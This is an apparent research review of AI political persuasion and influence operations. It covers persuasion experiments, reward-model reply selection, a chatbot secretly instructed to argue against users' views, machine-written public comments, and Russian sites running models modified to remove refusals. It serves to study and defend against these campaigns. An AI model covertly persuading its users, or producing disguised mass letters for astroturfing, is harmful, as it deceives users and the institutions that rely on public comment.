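In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), a preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, each of the 14 smallest models had only about 350 readers, while each of the two hosted models had about 2,400, according to the assignment probabilities. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the uncertainty in comparing a small model with a hosted one is about 3.4 points either way, or nearly four after allowing for chance variation in the 30 messages each model wrote. An experiment like this would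 miss a real gap of three points more often than it found it. The individual comparison therefore cannot show that the models were equally persuasive, though it does make a very large advantage for the hosted models unlikely. Individual models can also do better than the line predicts for their size, and if the true curve levels off, the gap at the top is smaller than 4.7 points.

The researchers then looked for what larger models did better. They gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the side it was supposed to. This score predicted how persuasive a model was, but message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not. Models that averaged two points or fewer were not persuasive. Once the researchers adjusted for the score, model size no longer had a significant effect.

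For example, suppose every successful message moves readers eight points and every failed one moves them none. A small model that succeeds four times in ten would average 3.2 points, and a large one that succeeds nine times in ten would average 7.2. The large model would look more than twice as persuasive, although its successful messages are no better. Someone who read the small model's drafts and discarded the failures would remove the difference, much as removing two articles did for GPT-3.

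Both hosted models already had the highest possible coherence score, so a larger model could not improve on it. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not assign coherence at random, and it may accompany another quality they did not measure. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the ten human messages in the experiment. For single messages, then, a better model mostly gives a propagandist fewer bad drafts, which limits how much a developer can prevent by withholding its largest model.

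### Conversation against a single message

A model can also answer objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average, which took about nine minutes. Others instead read a 200-word message by the same model.

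Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.94 points more than reading a message it wrote, an increase of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. In the version of the paper accepted by *Science*, GPT-4.5's message shifted opinions by 6.9 points, so its conversations shifted them by about 10.5 points.

The conversations differed from the static messages in length as well as in letting people reply, since a nine-minute conversation contains much more material than a message that takes a minute to read. The conversations were more persuasive, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from being able to reply. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The *Levers* experiments deserve more weight on this question because they had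 enough participants to detect a three-point difference reliably.

Larger models were also more persuasive in conversation, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in their main round of training. But two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, because OpenAI had changed the later training between August 2024 and March 2025.

### Training a model to persuade

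OpenAI presumably did not make that change to win political arguments, but Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models for that purpose. They first fine-tuned open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations they had collected. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

Choosing between replies worked much better. The researchers trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, this raised the effect of a conversation from about 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Hosted models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly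 because their replies varied less, which left less to choose from.

The researchers concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems in this way, beyond the reach of any developer's safeguards. They are probably right about computing power, but the small model depended on an expensive reward model. This was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's own service on 56,283 conversations, each with measurements of a real person's opinion. A propagandist would need similar data, and people rarely report how much a social media post has changed their minds.

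In the same experiments, giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to the effect on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction and found that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models considerably less persuasive.

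### More claims, and more false ones

The methods that made models more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments generally also led them to make more factual claims. Many of those claims were wrong. Of 466,769 claims that the researchers checked with the help of a model, 81% were mostly accurate. Accuracy dropped when models tried hardest to inform:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Accurate claims |
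|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025, told to rely on facts | Increased | 62%, against 78% with other instructions |
| GPT-4o, from the August 2024 to the March 2025 version | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Reward model added to open-weight models | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded no better. Across all conditions, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims more likely appeared because a model told to produce a great many facts runs out of true ones.

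The reason a claim is false makes little difference to the person hearing it. In a later series of experiments with newer models, participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. A campaign therefore gains nothing from lying, and leaving a model's errors uncorrected does it no harm.

### Models against human experts

That later series tested models against professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for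 prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved a little, possibly by chance. No human persuader's individual estimate was higher than the average for AI.

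The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to about 55 words and made them wait as long as a person would, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, this number predicted persuasion very closely.

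The models won by supplying more material than a person can type in the same time, and that advantage lasts only while someone keeps reading. For mass-produced text, this limit matters more than the main result, because a post or a letter to a newspaper has a fixed length and a human writer can spend hours on it. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that single messages by models are no more persuasive than human ones.

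These contests used only hosted models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Open-weight models also write far faster than people, so they may have much of the same advantage, but nobody has tested them against the debaters.

Models also do well against advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le measured the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants. A conversation with one of four models raised it by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. Part of that difference may again come from the amount of material, because the chatbots produced a median of 614 words, more than anyone could say in a one-minute video. Earlier research with an older model had found no significant difference between chatbots and advertising.

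### What is left after a month, and after ten

Most experiments measure opinions within minutes. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained. By then, a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

In a longer follow-up to the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The models' remaining effect is more than one might expect so long after a 14-minute conversation, since people had heard plenty of other arguments in the meantime. But a campaign that depends on such effects would do best to reach people shortly before they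 vote.

These figures describe conversations. If the effect of a static message that moved readers six points faded at the same rate as in the *Levers* conversations, a little over two points would remain after a month. This estimate is a guess, because the single-message results above all come from surveys taken right after reading.

### Opinions and actions

People can agree with a statement in a survey without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave participants the chance to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

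The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how much it increased signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. One reason may be that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign could therefore get its supporters to act while changing hardly any minds, and a survey of opinions would not detect that effect.

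Models can also raise money. When Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give away part of a £1 bonus, those who had talked to a model gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more than the control group. Those who had talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. Signing a petition and giving away pennies are small acts, and none of these experiments measured how anyone voted.

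### Persuasion without a captive audience

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to read a message or start a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. The voters first spent four weeks getting used to it.

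For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions. Whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation, it argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

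The open conversation shifted opinion about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, by 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034 on a three-question scale. The researchers also calculated the effect on a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation would have changed the result by 21 points and the covert campaign by 1 point. The covert campaign's effect on the vote could be due to chance, since the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Only the three-question scale gave some evidence that the covert campaign had any effect, and that result was barely significant.

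The main obstacle was finding a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had picked the subject because it relates to jobs, money and AI, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across it. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the app, but 40% still never encountered the subject.

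Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect of covert persuasion was about 0.07 standard deviations, far below that of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also made the gap look larger, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while much of the covert persuasion had happened weeks earlier. For people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument in the final 24 hours, the estimate rose to 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect.

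Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If the chatbot had argued harder, it would probably have changed more minds, but it would also have driven away more users.

Velez and colleagues tested the case of a company that secretly instructs its own chatbot. A propagandist who posts articles and comments does not have to wait for a conversation to reach the subject, but the posts compete with everything else on the screen, and nobody pays people to finish them. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in twenty reads a post as carefully as a survey participant would. A message that moves those readers six points would then move the whole audience by an average of 0.3 points. None of the experiments described here measured the effect of machine-written posts in people's own feeds.

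## Varying text for thousands of recipients

A language model can write a different text for every recipient almost as cheaply as it writes one text for all of them. Customisation can mean either of two practices with different aims. Tailoring changes the argument to suit the reader, so that a letter about library hours emphasises homework for a parent and company for a pensioner. Rewording changes only the sentences, so that a thousand copies of one argument look like letters from a thousand people. Rewording works on someone who sees the texts together, such as a regulator's clerk or a legislator's assistant, and takes the number of separate letters as a sign of public feeling. Tailoring has added little persuasive effect in the largest experiments, while machine-written letters have passed for real correspondence in two field tests.

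### How much tailoring adds

In the *Levers* experiments on political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving a model information about the person it was talking to. The simplest was to put the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it in the prompt. They also fine-tuned models on data that combined this material with nine more facts, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they trained a reward model that used all this information to choose between possible replies.

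On average, personalisation moved opinions 0.43 points further (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment. The gain is probably real, because the interval excludes zero, but it is much smaller than the gain from telling models to supply facts and evidence, which requires no personal data.

An earlier study by Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring single messages to readers' demographic attributes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that this did not prove tailoring useless. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected other methods might do more. The *Levers* experiments then tried several methods with fuller information, and the estimated gain rose from zero to about half a point.

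### Why other studies found more

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that ChatGPT's messages were significantly more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile. The 1,788 participants were split across seven sub-studies of about 255 each. Studies that small tend to reach statistical significance only when the estimated effect is large, so the true effect may well be smaller than the published one.

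In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents sociodemographic data about the participant they were debating. When GPT-4 had this data, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than with human opponents. In pairs where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive side 64.4% of the time, which is equivalent to odds of 1.812 to 1.

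That figure includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people even without personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The original article reported this difference as significant, but in September 2026 Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* saying that they had made a calculation error and that the result could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from no benefit from tailoring to a very large one.

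The choice of comparison also matters in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, in which 440 people, and then another 804, rated ten real political advertisements from Facebook. People found an advertisement more persuasive the better its text matched their level of openness to experience, a personality trait. This design compares well-matched readers with badly matched ones. If a good match adds two points and a bad match subtracts two, the measured difference is four, but a campaign that replaced a neutral text with a matched one would gain only two. Participants also rated how persuasive the advertisements seemed, which may not reflect any change in their views on the issue.

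Personality may be more useful to a persuader than the opinions and demographic facts that Hackenburg and colleagues supplied. But a campaign can find out a recipient's age and district far more easily than their personality. Conversation could also explain part of the difference, because people reveal what they care about as they talk, which makes information collected beforehand less useful. If so, tailoring should help most in single texts, yet Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain there.

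*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research published up to October 2025, describes the results on microtargeting as mixed. A campaign that sends single texts and has only ordinary demographic data would probably gain between zero and half a point from microtargeting, on a message that moves readers about six points. Personal details can also make complaints with the same point look like letters from different people, such as a night-shift nurse and a retired plumber.

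### One argument in thousands of wordings

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, received about 22 million public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner write that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of them. One campaign for repeal produced more than 8 million comments, and a student who opposed repeal used a script to produce 7 million.

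Some campaigns tried to disguise their copies by swapping synonyms. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* illustrates this with a sentence from a campaign of 1.3 million comments. A program picks one of three similar phrases for each of the sentence's eight parts, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Every version has the same parts in the same order, so an analyst who notices the pattern can find them all. A language model doesn't use a fixed template, so it leaves no such pattern.

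American agencies have to consider relevant comments but may disregard duplicates, so a thousand identical letters count for roughly as much as one. If the letters are reworded and nobody notices where they came from, they may count as a thousand separate comments.

In October 2019, Max Weiss tested whether anybody would notice machine-written comments when the federal government sought public views on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. He fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on comments about similar plans in 17 other states. Weiss read 2,082 of the 179,034 comments it generated and kept the 1,001 he judged coherent and relevant. A program on an old laptop submitted those over four days. The website seems to have blocked his computer after 897 comments, but all 1,001 got through, making up 55.3% of the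 1,810 that the government received. He had put a tag in each one, and when the comment period closed he withdrew them all and gave officials a list.

Weiss then asked people to tell his comments from the others. He kept only the 108 of 198 participants who correctly sorted at least five of six easy examples. They classified 49.63% of the comments correctly (interval 47.68 to 51.58%), no better than chance. Weiss had used only the best 48% of the drafts he read, which makes the model look better than it was, as selection did in the first Cornell test. Real public comments are also easy to imitate, because advocacy groups supply many of their phrases. But Weiss's acceptance rate is well above Musser's break-even point of about 25%, and he achieved it with one of the weakest models that anyone would now consider using.

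### Emails to state legislators

Kreps and Kriner tested GPT-3's letters on state legislators, who normally receive such letters. In 2020 they had students write letters for the left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, trained GPT-3 on those letters, and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators. They counted the replies because they reasoned that a busy office would ignore a letter that was plainly robotic or made no sense.

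Legislators answered GPT-3's emails about two percentage points less often than the students' emails. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, possibly by chance, and about four points worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. If each group had roughly 16,000 emails, chance alone would shift the overall difference by no more than about one point in 95% of experiments, so the legislators or their staff probably did notice something, but too rarely to protect themselves.

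Follow-up exchanges showed that mistakes had revealed some letters as machine-written. One began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", and others drifted from the position they were supposed to defend. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for letters that lacked local detail, such as specifics about the district. Current models make fewer of these mistakes, and a campaign can easily supply the name of a district.

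A reply also does not prove that the office believed the letter or that the legislator gave it any weight. Each legislator received only four or five emails, so the experiment tested whether individual letters were believable, not whether an office would become suspicious if hundreds arrived in the same week.

### Comments to California's air regulators

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote, it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with five or fewer for an ordinary agenda item. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation that appeared in GovTech, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered"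 platform for grassroots campaigns. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign but would not tell the reporters who had paid for it.

The agency's cybersecurity staff had written to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent the email and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency rightly decided that it had too few answers to draw a conclusion. Even if the five were a random sample, three denials would be compatible with about 15% to 95% of the emails being unauthorised.

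Despite the headline, the reporters could not establish how CiviClick had used AI. The company's website advertises help with writing custom letters in place of form letters. Its chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If that is accurate, about 4% of them responded, and the company may have used AI only to vary the wording of letters that real people had approved. The three denials suggest that not every letter had been approved.

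Some later accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill on the subject, quotes a coalition of local governments. The coalition wrote that a consultant generated the emails with AI tools and that "many" of the people the agency contacted had not known about the emails.

Nobody has shown that the emails decided the vote either. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it, and the result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides. But the board had also heard from dozens of local governments and business groups that opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any penalty on gas appliances.

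The evidence of forgery is stronger for the San Francisco Bay Area, though it concerns far fewer letters. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters to the regional air regulator, which was considering how to phase out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid the company. Residents told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never written the letters sent under their names. The Sierra Club (2026), which campaigns for the phase-out, identified the platform as Speak4 and asked prosecutors to investigate. The regulator's staff noted the local opposition and recommended a one-year delay. The oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the same quarter, but the Council did not answer Green's questions about what the money was for.

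A British service called Objector searches planning applications for grounds on which a resident could object, and writes the letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites it alongside the Californian cases, but its customers are real people who want their objections sent. A planning office may still struggle with the number of letters, even though nobody has deceived it about who holds the opinion.

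### What 10,000 letters cost

A 300-word letter is about 400 tokens, so 10,000 letters come to 4 million tokens. Providers of hosted models charge by the token, and at an illustrative price of $10 per million, the letters would cost $40 in total, or 0.4 cents each. At the 2023 prices that Musser used, they would have cost between $50 and $2,500.

A writer who earns $6 an hour and produces 15 short posts in that time writes about 450 words an hour. At that speed a letter takes 40 minutes and costs $4. If checking is again six times as fast as writing, and three drafts in four are usable, the options compare as follows:

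| Method | Cost of 10,000 letters |
|---|---|
| People write every letter | $40,000 |
| A model writes and a person checks | about $8,900 |
| A model writes and nobody checks | $40 |

When a person checks the drafts, the model accounts for about $53 of the $8,900 cost. Doubling the model's price would hardly change the total, so a provider can do little to discourage such a campaign by charging more.

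The table leaves out the hardest part, which is finding 10,000 people to sign. According to CiviClick, the South Coast campaign approached 25 people for every letter sent. A campaign that uses people's names without asking avoids that work, but any of those people can then expose it, as the Bay Area residents did. The figures also leave out contact details, delivery and the lobbying that usually goes on at the same time. The comparison with paid writers does not apply to every campaign, because some have supporters who write their own letters for free.

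### Invented people who stay in character

A fake account that argues with people online has to keep the same persona for months, and writers who run dozens of accounts make mistakes. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether small models running on consumer hardware can keep up such a persona. He defined eight personas by their politics, style and tone, and had four models reply as each of them to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In a second round, the models answered a counter-argument in the same personas. A model then scored the 11,520 replies for how well they fitted the persona.

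The persona description affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When the personas had to answer a counter-argument, their replies kept closer to the assigned ideology and were more often extreme. Olejnik concluded that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting campaigns and the accounts and infrastructure behind them.

The experiment supports this only in part. It compared small models with one another, so it cannot show how much better a large hosted model would be. One of the four models that wrote the replies also scored them, and no person checked its scores. A model can also stay in character without persuading anyone, and Olejnik did not try to measure persuasion.

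Olejnik also suggests that consistency could expose these accounts, since real people change their tone with the subject, their mood and who they are talking to. An account that sounds the same about taxes, football and a friend's illness would deserve a closer look. But earlier research that he cites found that most models express less stable values than people do, and some human campaigners are very repetitive. Anyone using consistency to identify fake accounts would first need to know how much real accounts vary.

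*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of accounts instead. The researchers built a simulated social network with up to 100,000 agents. Some play ordinary users, and others play operators who pose as ordinary users while a hidden manager guides them. The program records which posts each user sees and changes that user's simulated opinions according to fixed rules. It then compares the result with an otherwise identical run without operators. Because the researchers set the rules, the simulation does not estimate how much real people's opinions would change, and they do not claim it does.

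Olejnik and colleagues argue that a single post or account may look normal, and that the evidence of a campaign lies in coordination: who posts when, how accounts divide roles, and how a story travels from one account to the next. They also describe campaigns in which real people post centrally written text from their own accounts. If CiviClick's description of the South Coast campaign is accurate, that campaign resembled this arrangement, and consistency checks would not detect it because the people are real.

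### What institutions can check

An agency can check whether the letters it receives are genuine by asking a random sample of the people who supposedly sent them. If one letter in ten is forged, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one forgery. A sample of 200 would show the share of forged letters to within about seven percentage points. These figures assume that everyone answers, and at South Coast few did. Telephoning people, or asking every sender to confirm a comment before it goes on file, would work better.

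Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to keep out programs. The familiar picture puzzles worked because computers were bad at understanding images, but computers are no longer bad at this. The puzzles were also never a way to verify the name on a letter.

Identity checks also have drawbacks. California's open-meetings law lets people comment to local bodies without giving their name or address. Oakland Privacy, which opposed SB 1159, argued that officials could not reliably separate human from machine comments without invading the senders' privacy. It also pointed out that advocates legitimately send thousands of bulk emails.

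The governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as members of the public when agencies take comments, and nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own letters, as long as they send no more than an ordinary person might. This distinction is sensible because a pensioner who gets help with the wording does not mislead the agency about who sent the letter.

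Enforcing the law will be harder. Prosecutors will have to prove that someone used AI and that they knew the named sender had not agreed, and nobody has established either at South Coast. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that large AI developers must provide under an earlier California act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, those tools cover audio, images and video, so they would not help with an emailed letter.

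Agencies can also give less weight to the number of comments, because a public consultation on a rule is not a vote, and an argument that exposes a flaw in the rule is equally good whether one person or ten thousand people make it. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article published some months before ChatGPT was released, concluded that agencies should take measures against such comments but that the comments were not yet a crisis.

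Judging comments by their content instead of counting them works less well for testimony than for argument. One of Weiss's machine-written comments was written as if by a social worker with 35 years' experience in Idaho, and an official who ignored the count might still have believed the story. It also takes more time. Staff can read a form letter once and count the copies, but reading 20,000 differently worded letters at five minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks.

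Legislators cannot ignore numbers so easily, since part of their job is to know how many constituents want something. Letters used to be a fair guide because writing one took effort. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, recommends holding more public hearings and surveying people the government already knows have used a service. Whoever runs a survey chooses whom to ask, so a campaign cannot change the result by sending more letters.

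## What documented campaigns did and how far they reached

Since at least 2023, propagandists have used language models to rewrite news, write batches of comments, translate for foreign audiences and supply copy for invented journalists. Most of the campaigns that investigators have documented reached few real people. Those that reached more usually had other resources, such as accounts with large followings, access to real news outlets or staff on the ground. The record is skewed toward hosted models, because investigators see far more of what people do with those than with models on their own machines.

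### How investigators find out

Careless operators sometimes publish text that includes the model's comments on its instructions. These comments are strong evidence that a model wrote the article and may reveal what the operator asked for, but they do not identify the operator. Anyone who reads the articles before publishing them can delete the comments, so their absence does not show that a person wrote the article.

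Shared infrastructure connects sites. Operators tend to register web addresses in batches with the same throwaway email accounts and host the sites on the same servers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) lists 35 supposedly American news sites that were registered on a single day and almost certainly share one server. This suggests a common operator, but doesn't identify who funds the sites or which model writes their text.

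The provider of a hosted model can read the prompts, and operators often use chatbots for office work as well as propaganda. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help write updates for their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia. No outsider could have seen this material. But people reporting to their bosses have reason to exaggerate, and a provider sees only the work done with its own model. The provider also decides which cases to publish, and others can rarely check the underlying records.

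Sanctions and leaks can reveal who gives the orders and who pays. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that seems to have used AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. But company documents may describe ambitions or sales pitches, so investigators need to check them against activity they can find online.

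For open-weight models, investigators have no account records, so they depend on a mistake in the published text, an exposed server, a leak or a boast. Most of the recent cases were reported by providers, including those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's model Claude from December 2025 to August 2026. Investigators therefore cannot tell from a count of known cases which kind of model propagandists prefer.

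### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

The best measurements of what a model does for a working campaign come from DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet with fictitious journalists. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. Most of its articles probably served to make the site look genuine, so that readers would trust the false stories planted among them. One false story claimed that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media.

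For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything the site had posted and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day. Until 20 September, the operators had copied articles word for word, mainly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site. After that, they used a model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. One early article contained a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leftover notes contained importance scores for news stories, so the operators probably also used a model to help choose what to publish.

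The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues based the earlier level mainly on the site's busier months. Using the two slow months just before the change would have made the increase look larger. They could not rule out that the operators had also hired staff or changed their plans.

The operators had been copying and pasting articles rather than paying for writing, so cheaper writing cannot explain the increase. Copying had limited them to articles that already had the right slant, which only a few sites published. With a model, they could change the tone of an ordinary news report. Leftover notes mention instructions to be cynical about the American government and NATO, and to favour Republicans over Democrats.

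Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. They had software divide each article among 28 topics and calculated its entropy, a measure of how evenly the article is spread across them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article about topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero. With natural logarithms, an article that is 92% about one topic and 8% about another scores 0.28, and one split 84% to 16% scores 0.44. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

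However, this average measures how much a typical article mixes topics, so a site that ran one article on each of 28 topics would score zero. The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range, because general news outlets cover more subjects than partisan ones. A separate classifier found more content about guns and crime in October than in June, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have intended this increase, or it may have been a side effect of the new sources.

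To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims. The rewritten ones were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible. Ten articles from each period is a small sample, but the result agrees with the earlier experiment on GPT-3 and real propaganda. It suggests that the operators published more without an obvious loss of quality. The experiment did not measure how many people read the site of their own accord.

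### CopyCop and its own servers

After the exposure, the operators quickly set up similar sites that posed as outlets in other American cities. The security company Recorded Future calls the network CopyCop, and others call it Storm-1516. In 2025, the network had created more than 300 sites by September, including 94 aimed at the German election and at least 141 that posed as French news outlets. Some of the sites published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before.

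Recorded Future judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, the GRU helped pay for the servers that run his language models.

By 2025 the network seems to have replaced hosted models with open-weight ones. At a Moscow round table that January, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. He later showed a French television crew some code for running a model locally. Recorded Future's analysts also found a login page for such software at a web address linked to him. They concluded that he was probably using small, 8-billion-parameter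 models based on Llama 3 and modified to remove refusals.

Dougan's statements, his code and the login page together are good evidence that the network runs its own models. The evidence for the exact version is weaker. It rests partly on an article in which the model's output gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, and the cutoff dates that models generate are often wrong.

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) tested the attribution on 2,646 of the network's French articles. The researchers had seven open-weight models rewrite these and 2,385 articles by French journalists, on the theory that a model changes machine-written text less than human text. All three Llama 3 models changed the propaganda less than the journalists' articles. So did two models from the French Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, and one of these showed the largest difference. The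 results are consistent with Llama but don't distinguish it from Mistral, and the operators may have used both.

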